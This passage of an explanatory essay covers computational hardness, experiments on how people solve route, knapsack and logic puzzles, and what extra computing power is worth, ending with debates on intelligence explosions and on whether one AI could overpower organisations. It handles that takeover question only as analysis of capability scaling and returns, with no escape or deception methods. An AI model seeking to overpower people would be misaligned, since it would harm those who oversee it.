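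Sajedinia, Pizlo and Hélie (2019), in *Investigating the role of the visual system*, tested how well people find short tours when distances don't match those on the screen. They gave 91 students maps of 50 dots. The group with ordinary maps drew tours 12.6 percent longer than the shortest. For another group, half the dots were red and half blue, and travelling between colours counted as twice the distance on the screen. Their tours were 20.7 percent longer than the shortest by that measure. A third group saw the red and blue dots with ordinary distances and did as well as the first, so the colours alone did no harm.

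The researchers compared people with a computer model of vision that divides the dots into clusters, then into smaller clusters, and joins them up. On ordinary maps the model's error was 14.2 percent, close to the students'. When the maps included colour costs, which the model ignores, its error rose to 34.5 percent. The students' error was lower than that, so they must have had some way of allowing for costs they couldn't see.

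People differ more in that ability than in drawing ordinary tours. *Disentangling perceptual and analytical processes* (Baradaran, VanDrunen and colleagues, 2026) used the same kind of two-colour problem and found errors from 3 to 32 percent. Several people visited all the dots of one colour before the other, while others changed colour more often, in one case 22 times on average. An average error across people is therefore less informative for problems that require calculation than for ones they can solve by looking.

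### Packing a knapsack

In the knapsack problem, a person has to choose the most valuable set of items that stays within a weight limit. Suppose the limit is 10 kilograms and the items are a 6-kilogram radio worth $90 and two 5-kilogram jackets worth $70 each. The greedy method starts with the item worth the most per kilogram, which is the radio. Neither jacket then fits within the limit, so the total is $90, while the two jackets together would have been worth $140.

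Murawski and Bossaerts (2016), in *How Humans Solve Complex Problems*, gave 20 people eight knapsack puzzles with 10 to 12 items each. A computer showed the total weight and value of the items chosen so far, and each person had two attempts of up to four minutes at each puzzle. Participants found the best set of items in 37.4 percent of attempts. Filling the knapsack at random as many times as participants did would have found it about 10 percent of the time.

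The value of their answers was much closer to perfect, averaging 97.4 percent of the maximum. A randomly filled knapsack would have been worth 85.3 percent. But twelve items have only 4,096 combinations, which a computer can check in a fraction of a millisecond.

People often began with the greedy method and then swapped items. Fewer people succeeded when the greedy method was further from the best answer. Murawski and Bossaerts measured this distance by the smallest number of items that somebody has to choose correctly before the greedy method can complete the best set. In the example that number is one, because once a jacket is in the knapsack, the radio no longer fits but the other jacket does. People were also reluctant to remove items they had put in early, even when those were mistakes.

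Participants also didn't seem to know when they had found the best set. Of those who found it on the first attempt, 31 percent failed to find it on the second. This is due as much to the problem as to the people, because adding up the value of a set is easy, but showing that no other set is worth more may require a search.

Trying harder doesn't necessarily help. Murawski and Bossaerts found that people spent most of their search time without any further gain in value. *Not so smart?* (2023) tested stimulant drugs with the same eight puzzles and reported that the drugs increased people's effort but lowered its quality.

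### The same instances are hard for people and programs

In *Task-independent metrics of computational hardness predict human cognitive performance*, Franco, Doroc and colleagues (2022) asked whether the instances that slow down algorithms are also hard for people. Every question had a yes-or-no answer, so guessing would be right half the time. They chose the instance sizes in advance so that people would get about 85 percent right.

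| Problem | Size | Time limit | Correct answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3-SAT | 5 switches | 110 seconds | 87% |
| Is there a tour no longer than a given limit? | 20 cities | 40 seconds | 85% |
| Is there a knapsack worth at least a given amount? | 6 items | 25 seconds | 83% |

People spent an average of a minute on each 3-SAT puzzle and still got about one in eight wrong, even though a puzzle's five switches have only 32 possible settings.

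Puzzles of the same size varied a good deal in difficulty. Among random puzzles with five switches, nearly all have a solution with 10 rules, about half do with 24, and hardly any do with 35. Computer programs need the most work on average for puzzles near the point where half have a solution. The researchers therefore used puzzles with 10, 24 and 35 rules, and people made the most mistakes on the ones with 24. People also made the most mistakes on tours and knapsacks when about half of random instances could meet the limit. They spent longer on these than on puzzles with loose limits, but the extra time didn't make up for the difficulty. *Generic properties of a computational task predict human effort and performance* (2021) had already reported this pattern for knapsacks.

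The distance between the limit in the question and the best possible answer is a better predictor of accuracy on a single puzzle. If the shortest tour is 1,000 kilometres, it is easy to see that a tour under 1,300 exists but hard to tell whether one under 1,005 does. Differences of this kind accounted for 74 percent of the variation in accuracy between tour problems, 47 percent for knapsack problems and 17 percent for 3-SAT.

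Franco and colleagues suggest that difficulty comes partly from the instance itself, whether a person or a program is solving it. The results fit that view, but someone who only estimated the shortest tour by eye would also make the most mistakes when the limit was close to that tour's length. So people and programs can fail on the same instances without searching in the same way. The experiment is evidence against pure trial and error, though. Impossible puzzles all have the same number of wrong answers to try, yet people found some harder than others, which suggests that they ruled out groups of answers together.

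### Looking ahead in games

In the 1940s the Dutch psychologist Adriaan de Groot asked chess players to think aloud. Grandmasters chose better moves than strong club players but did not look much further ahead. Even a small difference in depth can mean a large difference in work, though, because each further move multiplies the number of lines to follow.

Bas van Opheusden and colleagues (2023) found a clearer effect of skill in *Expertise increases planning depth in human gameplay*. They studied a version of four-in-a-row played on a four-by-nine board. The game is simple enough to model but too complicated for most people to play perfectly. Their computer model scores a position by features such as three pieces in a row with room for a fourth. It explores the most promising lines first, drops moves that look much worse than the best, and sometimes overlooks a feature, as people do.

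When the researchers fitted this model to people's moves, they found that stronger players planned further ahead and overlooked less. They found the greater depth both in the laboratory and in a very large set of games from a mobile app. Nobody can observe planning depth directly, so the result depends on the model, although the model also predicted how long people would think and where they would look. Practice seems to have increased the amount of search and improved the evaluation that guides it. Chess programs have improved in the same two ways over the last thirty years.

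### The tractable cognition thesis

Many theories in psychology describe people as finding the best plan, the best explanation or the most probable cause. Franco and colleagues note that computer scientists have shown that many such models of planning, learning and reasoning are computationally infeasible. In *The Tractable Cognition Thesis* (2008), Iris van Rooij argues that an infeasible theory cannot be right as it stands. If people do something within seconds, it must be computable within seconds with a brain's resources.

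Van Rooij argues that the time people need to solve a problem may grow exponentially with some feature of the situation, as long as that feature is small whenever they succeed. She considers it too strict to say that people can only do what takes polynomial time. The treewidth method for satisfiability, which takes time 2^w · n, meets her condition when the treewidth w is small.

The tours that people draw give another example. In 2006 Vladimir Deineko and colleagues published an exact method for maps with n dots, k of them in the interior, that takes about

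2^k · k² · n

steps. For 20 dots, that is about 5,000 steps if four are in the interior and 340 million if 16 are. MacGregor and Ormerod used exactly this range in their experiment, and found that interior dots made problems harder for people too. This doesn't show that people use Deineko's method. On Dry and colleagues' maps, a typical problem with 120 dots had 108 in the interior, far too many for it, and people settled for longer tours.

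The thesis limits what psychologists can sensibly claim about minds, but it doesn't quantify human ability. *Uncertainty and computational complexity* treats that as an open empirical question and predicts that people can solve only instances that fit within their time and memory. A machine with more of both would face the same kind of limit. If the cost is 2^k · k² · n, where k is the number of interior dots, a million times more computing power would let the machine handle somewhat fewer than 20 more interior dots.

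### Language models with and without tools

A language model that searches by writing out its reasoning has some of the same trouble as a person with a pencil. Suppose it needs 20 tokens to write down and check one setting of the switches in a 3-SAT puzzle. Trying every setting of 19 switches would take more than 10 million tokens, while an ordinary program can try them all in well under a second.

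In tests from 2025, models working without tools succeeded less often as puzzles grew. Bill Yuchen Lin and colleagues gave models 1,000 logic-grid puzzles, in which clues determine who lives in which house and keeps which pet. OpenAI's o1 solved 97 percent of the smallest puzzles and about 42 percent of the largest, which each have more than ten billion possible arrangements. Anjiang Wei and colleagues turned satisfiability formulas into stories and asked models whether each had a solution. On the hard ones with no solution, OpenAI's o4-mini was right 65 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent for guessing. Much stronger models have since replaced both, so these scores don't show what a model could do at the end of 2026.

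They are also weak evidence about a model that can run code, because it can translate the puzzle into rules and pass them to a satisfiability solver. The model can then solve puzzles as large as the solver can handle, and the main risk is a mistake in the translation. The same is true of a person who knows how to use the solver.

### One person, a person with software, an organisation

The size of a machine's lead therefore depends on how many people it competes with and what tools they have. A machine might have a million times the computing power used to set the travelling salesman record, but no better program than Concorde. If Concorde's running time kept growing as 1.24^√n, the largest problem that machine could solve exactly would have about 128,000 cities, up from the record of 85,900. The table compares this with what people can do. The growth formula is unreliable at such sizes,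 so the last column is only a rough guide.

| Who is solving | Largest exact solution | Machine's lead |
|---|---|---|
| One unaided person | about 25 cities | 5,000 times as many |
| One person with Concorde, a single processor core and a day | 8,197 cities | 16 times as many |
| A research group with many computers and months | 85,900 cities | 1.5 times as many |

The figure for an unaided person is generous. Zaborski quotes a 2001 experiment in which the best human tours of 25 cities were the shortest possible, but the people who drew them could not have proved it. Most of the 5,000-fold lead disappears once the person has a free program.

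The lead is even smaller when measured in kilometres. If an unaided person's tour is 11 percent longer than the shortest possible one, a perfect solver can shorten it by 10 percent. If the person runs Helsgaun's program for an hour on a problem like the Korean one, a perfect solver can shorten the resulting tour by less than a tenth of a percent.

Adding people who have no software helps much less than adding software. In the knapsack experiment, each person looked at 3.6 percent of the possible sets on average, and the 20 people together looked at 42.1 percent. For every puzzle, at least one of them found the best set quickly. Since anyone can compare two totals, a group that shared its answers would have solved all eight puzzles, including one that people failed in 97 percent of attempts. Yi, Steyvers and colleagues (2012) found that combining several people's tours can also produce a better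 tour than most of the originals.

But exponential search costs soon limit a larger group too. If people checked every way of packing the knapsack, a million of them could handle only about 20 more items than one person in the same time. A standard program does far better by considering the items one at a time and storing only the best value for each total weight. For 1,000 items and a weight limit of 190,000 units, that takes about 190 million steps, which a computer can complete in less than a second. Organisations solve large problems mainly because some of their members have found such methods and the rest can use them.

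Chess shows the same drop in the machine's lead. Stockfish is rated hundreds of points above the best unaided player. In correspondence chess, players have days for each move and may consult programs. Nearly all top-level correspondence games end in a draw, so a stronger program would win few more of them.

The two sides of the debate often compare AI with different baselines. *Complexity no Bar to AI* quotes Naam's example of an AI twice as intelligent as the entire team that built it. Walsh compares a machine with the same machine a few years later. Both start from a high baseline, so the next improvement looks small. Those who point to chess and Go usually compare a program with one unaided champion, so the improvement looks huge. Genewein and colleagues set a higher bar by defining superintelligence as outperforming large groups of experts.

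The relevant comparison depends on the question. An employer choosing between a clerk and a machine to plan deliveries should compare the machine with a clerk who has route-planning software. The claim that one AI could overpower everyone else should be judged against organisations with their own data centres and AI systems. If the AI uses the same methods as they do, more computing power lets it solve only slightly larger problems than they can. A large lead would require a method that they don't have and can't quickly copy.

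## What a small increase in solvable size is worth

A superhuman machine might be able to solve only slightly larger problems than a well-equipped organisation can. People who argue from exponential costs conclude that the machine would then gain only slightly more, and that such small gains would matter little in the long run. Critics reply that a small advantage can be enough to win a competition outright. Some fields have records of what extra computing power achieved, and these provide some evidence.

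### Five fields and their computers

Thompson and colleagues collected such records for chess, Go, weather forecasting, protein folding and oil exploration. For each field, they fitted a straight line to performance against the logarithm of the computing power used. The slope is the performance gain associated with a tenfold increase in computing power.

| Field | Measure of performance | Gain per tenfold increase | Data points |
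|---|---|---|---|
| Chess | Elo rating | 242 points | 31 |
| Go | Elo rating | 246 points | 104 |
| Weather | error of three-day temperature forecasts | 0.33 °F less | 22 |
| Protein folding | match with the real shape, from 0 to 100 | 6.7 points | 5 |
| Oil exploration | success rate of BP's exploratory offshore wells | 43 percentage points | 33 |

In all five fields, each equal step in performance required multiplying computing power. NOAA, the US weather agency, had almost a trillion times as much computing power in 2017 as in 1956. The average error of its three-day forecasts fell from 5.8 °F in 1972 to 3.0 °F in 2017.

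Progress in weather forecasting has been slow, but exponential search costs can't explain why. A weather model divides the atmosphere into cells, and doubling its resolution takes about eight times as much computation, which is polynomial growth. The European forecasting centre shrank its cells from 210 kilometres across in 1979 to 9 kilometres in 2016, so its solvable size grew a great deal, but the finer grid brought diminishing improvements in the forecasts. This supports the premise that solving larger problems brings only slightly greater rewards, even when the problems are not exponentially hard.

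The evidence from the other fields is uneven. Thompson and colleagues went through about 200 papers on protein structure prediction and found usable computing figures for only five programs. Two of the five were versions of AlphaFold, so the slope includes whatever AlphaFold gained from a better method. For oil, the team planned to study four companies but dropped three because the data were too sparse or implausible, leaving only BP. BP's 43 points also depend on a correction for time, because the success rate at any given level of computing power fell by 14 percentage points a year as the easy sites ran out. BP's computing power grew fairly steadily, by about 70 percent a year, so its effect is hard to separate from the effect of time.

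Thompson and colleagues argue that more computing power causes better results, since engineers test this before they buy it. NOAA, for example, can let a one-hour calculation run for two hours and see whether the forecast improves. Such tests are good evidence that computing power helps, but they don't confirm the slopes, which, as with the chess ratings, include gains from better programs.

Learned methods have since changed the relationship in weather forecasting. In 2023 Google DeepMind published GraphCast, a neural network that makes a ten-day forecast in under a minute on a single chip. It beat the leading physics-based model, which needs a supercomputer, on about 90 percent of 1,380 comparisons. On the historical line, a forecaster who used a thousandth of the computing power would have had errors one degree larger. The line therefore describes one family of methods, and another family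 can reach a different accuracy with the same computing power. GraphCast still needed physics-based models, both to reconstruct the 39 years of past weather it learned from and to help estimate the current weather from which each forecast starts.

The historical gains also look larger when stated in days of warning instead of degrees. The lines fitted to NOAA's three-day and four-day forecasts imply that ten times as much computing power would have made the four-day forecast of 2017 about as accurate as the three-day one. A third of a degree sounds trivial, but a farmer deciding when to harvest might value an extra day of warning highly.

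### Elo or odds

Chess ratings have the same ambiguity. By the Elo formula, a gain of 242 points multiplies the odds against a fixed opponent, meaning the ratio of the two players' expected scores, by 10^(242/400), or about 4. If ten times as much computing power multiplies the odds by 4, then

odds ∝ C^0.6,

where C is the computing power. A million times more computing power adds 1,452 Elo points, or multiplies the odds by about 4,300. Returns diminish on both scales, since doubling the odds takes about three times as much computing power. But a constant power of C is the kind of return that a polynomial cost gives, while equal steps for each tenfold increase are what an exponential cost gives. The same games fit either description.

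Felten had used the steady rise of chess ratings to argue that exponential progress in computers leads to only linear progress in AI. Some readers objected that the improvement in AI was exponential too, and he replied in Princeton CITP's *Singularity Skepticism 3* (2018). He granted that exponentiating every rating would produce a scale, which he called ExpElo, that predicts the same results. He still thought Elo was the more natural scale, because chess officials had adopted it long before anyone argued about AI. The US Chess Federation sorts players into classes 200 points wide. A reader answered that games only rank players, so any numerical ratings are arbitrary. Felten conceded that this was arguably true of chess, but he thought other tasks had an obvious measure, such as the share of images a program labels wrongly.

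Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, treats the odds as more fundamental than the Elo rating. In the statistical model behind the ratings, each player has a strength, the ratio of two players' strengths gives the odds, and the Elo rating is the logarithm of the strength. Ord concludes that it is unclear whether progress in computer chess is best described as linear or exponential.

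One of Thompson and colleagues' comparisons depends even more on the scale. They calculate that 1 percent more computing power raises a chess program's Elo rating by about 0.05 percent, and contrast this with physical capital, where 1 percent more raises national output by 0.25 to 0.4 percent. But Elo ratings have no natural zero. If officials added 2,000 points to every rating, the predicted game results would stay the same, but the 0.05 percent figure would fall by roughly half.

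Neither scale measures what the extra skill is worth. When a commenter asked Felten why an endless supply of near-perfect chess machines wouldn't count as an explosion, he replied that they would make very little difference to human life. The odds matter to someone who bets on chess programs, but for most other people, a program that is 4,300 times harder to beat is worth about as much as the one they already have.

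Skill at a game also has a ceiling. Suppose a program plays 50 moves a game and makes one wrong move in a hundred. It would make no mistakes in about half of its games, and in those it would average half the points against a perfect player. Its total score would be at least 25 percent, which puts it within 200 points of the highest possible rating. Felten cited research by Ken Regan that put this ceiling at around 3600, and expected progress to level off within a few years. Stafford writes in *Superhuman intelligence already exists* that the best engines now have ratings above 3600. Either the estimate was too low or the ratings come from scales that don't quite match.

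### Small advantages that accumulate

*Complexity no Bar to AI* compares Magnus Carlsen at his peak with Komodo, a leading chess program of 2016, which was rated 476 points higher. The formula gives Komodo an expected score of 94 percent per game. If there are no draws and one game doesn't affect the next, Komodo's chance of winning a five-game match is about 99.8 percent. On the same assumptions, much smaller advantages also grow if the match is long enough.

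| Chance of winning one game | Best of 5 | Best of 101 |
|---|---|---|
| 51% | 52% | 58% |
| 55% | 59% | 84% |
| 64% (a lead of 100 Elo points) | 75% | 99.8% |
| 94% (Komodo against Carlsen) | 99.8% | almost 100% |

Small differences have a larger effect when every step of a plan must succeed. A 50-step plan succeeds 36 percent of the time if each step is 98 percent reliable, 61 percent of the time at 99 percent, and 95 percent of the time at 99.9 percent. Halving the error rate doubles the length of plan that a solver can attempt. The longest plan with at least an even chance of success has 34 steps at 98 percent reliability and 68 at 99 percent. But raising reliability from 50 to 51 percent per step still leaves a 50-step plan with almost no chance of success.

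The calculation also assumes that the first mistake is fatal. If a solver with 98 percent reliability notices every failed step and can retry it once, the chance of failing a step twice is only 0.04 percent, and the 50-step plan works 98 percent of the time. A weaker solver that checks its work can therefore beat a stronger one that doesn't. Higher reliability helps most when mistakes are hard to notice or impossible to undo.

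When profit margins are narrow, a small saving can raise profit substantially. *Complexity no Bar to AI* gives the example of a shipping company that removes the last 1 or 2 percent of inefficiency from its planning. If the company spends $97 million to earn $100 million, cutting its costs by 1 percent raises its profit by about a third. But that much inefficiency may not remain. For the pure travelling salesman problem, free software already finds routes within a tenth of a percent of the shortest, and cutting costs by that much would raise profit by only about 3 percent. Real deliveries also involve traffic, drivers' hours and customers who aren't at home, so there may be more to save there.

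In oil exploration, a small improvement is valuable even without such magnification, because each mistake is so expensive. Thompson and colleagues cite an average cost of $650 million for an offshore well. A company that finds oil with half of its wells spends $1.3 billion per find. If better modelling raises its success rate to 55 percent, it spends about $1.18 billion. The saving of about $120 million per find could pay for a very large computer.

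Some improvements are worth nothing until they reach a threshold. An attacker who goes from searching all 80-bit keys to searching all 100-bit keys still can't read a message encrypted with a 128-bit key, if the cipher has no shortcut. In other work, small improvements can compound. If a discovery depends on ten factors that multiply together, such as finding a good question and interpreting the results, a scientist who is 10 percent better at each will be about 2.6 times as productive.

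Advantages can also accumulate over time. An investor who earns 7 percent a year turns $1 million into about $29 million in 50 years, while one who earns 8 percent ends up with about $47 million. But the lead grows like this only if the investor can keep reinvesting at the better rate. A large enough fund's own trades move prices against it, and competitors copy a method that works.

*Complexity no Bar to AI* also cites the history of intelligence. A cat has about 760 million neurons and a house mouse 71 million, but cats don't seem ten times as clever. People have 86 billion, 113 times as many as a cat. Each additional neuron presumably added less than the one before, yet people came to control most of the planet. The comparison is a good reason not to infer small consequences from diminishing returns. It is weaker evidence about computing power, because people also have language, hands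 and thousands of years of accumulated knowledge, which cats lack.

### When more thought stops helping

All the advantages above come from tasks where a better solver keeps getting better results. Many practical decisions are instead limited by missing information, which more thinking can't supply. This is probably the best argument for expecting a large lead in computing power to have small effects, and it doesn't depend on exponential costs.

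Heylighen (2026), in *The Evolutionary Origin of Values*, accepts that more computation greatly improves performance at chess, coding and theorem proving. But societies, markets and ecosystems are uncertain in a way that chess is not, because chance events keep disturbing them and nobody can observe everything that matters. A program with good data might detect rough patterns in when and where crime occurs, but it could not predict exactly who will commit which crime and when, because nobody has a record of people's changing feelings and circumstances.

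Forecasting has a simple formula for this limit. Suppose an event will happen with probability p, given everything that anyone could find out beforehand, and a forecaster announces the probability q. If we score the forecast by the squared difference between q and the outcome, which is 1 or 0, the average error is

p(1 − p) + (q − p)².

Better reasoning can shrink the second term to zero but can't reduce the first. For an event with a 70 percent chance, a perfect forecaster has an average error of 0.21. One who says 60 percent has an error of 0.22, and one who knows nothing and says 50 percent has an error of 0.25. In this example, the decent forecaster who says 60 percent gets three quarters of the possible improvement over knowing nothing.

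*AI as Normal Technology* (Narayanan and Kapoor, 2025) applies this reasoning to advanced AI. It predicts that AI will not meaningfully outperform people who work with AI at forecasting events or at persuasion. It also argues that games give misleading intuitions, because an advantage in speed rarely matters as much elsewhere. A reply, *ai is not normal technology*, argues that the predictions about forecasting and persuasion have already failed or soon will. Part of the disagreement may again come from the baseline, since a machine that beats any unaided forecaster may add little to a team that already has a similar machine.

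Uncertainty matters more the further away the goal is. Barak and Edelman argue in *AI will change the world, but won't take it over* that a sophisticated forecaster has a large advantage over a simple one in the short run, but that this advantage shrinks over longer periods as both approach the accuracy of a crude rule of thumb. A supercomputer predicts tomorrow's weather far better than the seasonal average does, but it is hardly any better for a particular day six months from now. Barak and Edelman expect the same of long-term strategy, so a machine that is brilliant at short tasks might plan a company's next ten years little better than its current managers would.

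Forecasting a chaotic system also requires exponentially more precise measurements as the forecast gets longer. If small errors in measuring the atmosphere double every two days, halving them extends a useful forecast by two days, and making them a thousand times smaller extends it by about 20. Real weather forecasts gain less than this, because errors at small scales grow faster than those at large ones. Meteorologists usually put the limit for day-to-day forecasts at roughly two weeks, and a faster computer can bring forecasts closer to that limit but can't extend it.

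A cap on accuracy does not always cap reward. Take again the event with a 70 percent chance, and suppose a market offers bets on many such events at prices that imply 60 percent. A bettor who knows the true chance and stakes a quarter of their money each time gains one-sixth of their capital with each win and loses a quarter with each loss. After 100 bets, with the expected 70 wins and 30 losses, they have about 8.7 times what they started with, even though their average forecasting error was only 0.01 lower than the market's. This would work only as long as other people kept offering the bets at the wrong price.

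A solver also doesn't always have to predict what it can control. *Complexity no Bar to AI* quotes a line attributed to John von Neumann: "All processes that are unstable we shall control." For example, a manufacturer that can't foresee which supplier will fail can keep spare parts or sign up a second supplier. Control takes money, equipment and other people's cooperation, which more computing power doesn't automatically provide. Heylighen would add that acquiring new information requires acting in the world, with instruments and experiments, which an AI working only on itself can't do.

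### Machines that design better machines

A small advantage might matter most if the solver could use it to improve itself. Naam modeled designing a mind as a problem in which the work required grows as N², so that an AI would design successors less intelligent than itself. *Complexity no Bar to AI* objects that the AI could produce an equally intelligent successor with almost no work by copying itself. Naam must therefore mean that each further gain takes more work than the last. His calculations also hold computing power fixed.

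Even then, work that grows as N² need not stop progress. Suppose a machine of intelligence A does research at a rate proportional to A, and reaching intelligence A takes A² units of research in total. Going from A to A + 1 then takes about 2A units. Because the machine's speed also rises in proportion to A, each step takes about the same time, and intelligence grows at a steady pace. If the total research needed grows as 2^A instead, each step takes nearly twice as long as the one before, and growth is almost logarithmic.

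Ord writes the general form of such models as

dA/dt = f(A),

where the function f gives the speed of improvement at each level of ability. Everything depends on how fast f grows.

| Speed of improvement, f(A) | Growth of A over time t |
|---|---|
| A/2^A (exponential difficulty) | close to log t |
| constant (cost of N²) | t |
| log A (Felten's chess analogy) | about t·log t |
| A^0.6 (the same analogy, using odds) | t^2.5 |
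| A | exponential |
| A·log A | exponential of an exponential |
| A² | infinite at a finite date |

The chess analogy comes from an earlier post for Princeton CITP, in which Felten asked what would happen if designing machines were like playing chess. Exponential improvements in the designer would then produce only linear improvements in its designs. Intelligence, A, would therefore improve at a rate of log A and grow as t·log t, barely faster than linearly. Felten, who has worked on complexity theory, found this very plausible but said nobody can know for certain.

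The result changes a good deal if design skill grows like the odds in chess instead of the Elo rating. With the exponent from Thompson and colleagues' data, the speed of improvement is A^0.6, so A grows as t^2.5. A increases 100,000-fold between times 100 and 10,000, compared with about 200-fold in Felten's version. This is still slower than exponential growth and involves no explosion. We can't determine from chess which version is right, because the models depend on how much faster AI research goes when the researchers improve, and that has to be measured in AI research.

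Changing the scale used to measure A matters less than it seems to. If A grows exponentially, its logarithm grows linearly, though the machines are the same. Ord shows that growth to infinity by a finite date survives such a change, since the logarithm of A becomes infinite at the same date. But he thinks such growth is hard to achieve, because each round of improvement takes time. If designing and training a successor always takes at least a week, there are only finitely many rounds before any date, and each adds a finite amount. Growth could still be faster than exponential until something else stopped it, such as a lack of data or hardware limits.

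Thorstad (2024), in *Against the singularity hypothesis*, doubts that growth would get that far. One of his five reasons is that intelligence grows more slowly than the computing power behind it, and he cites Thompson and colleagues in support. He adds that the number of transistors on the best chips rose about 33 million-fold between 1972 and 2022, but that few people would say computers became 33 million times more intelligent. He invites anyone who prefers another measure to supply one that shows exponential improvement.

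The odds of winning at chess are such a measure. So is the time horizon used by the evaluation group METR, which is the length of task, in human working time, that an AI can complete with a given reliability. Ord notes that the time horizon has grown exponentially in recent years, but warns that it could become infinite if an AI never failed at the kinds of task in the test, even if the AI wasn't good at everything. Neither measure meets Thorstad's further requirement that a measure's defenders explain why a higher score brings a proportional increase in the ability to design better machines.

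His other reasons don't depend on the choice of scale. Good ideas get harder to find. In medicine, a billion inflation-adjusted dollars of research led to more than forty approved drugs in the 1950s and less than one in the 2000s. Bottlenecks also limit progress. If nine-tenths of a process can go arbitrarily fast and the last tenth can't speed up, the whole process gets at most ten times faster. Semiconductor research became eighteen times less productive between 1971 and 2014, and the number of transistors on a chip kept doubling only because companies put in far more people and money. AI researchers that are cheap to copy could supply the labour, but companies would still have to build the factories.

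A tenfold speedup would fit a decade of progress at the human pace into each year. Although this would be less than an explosion, Ord considers it enough to create many of the same dangers.
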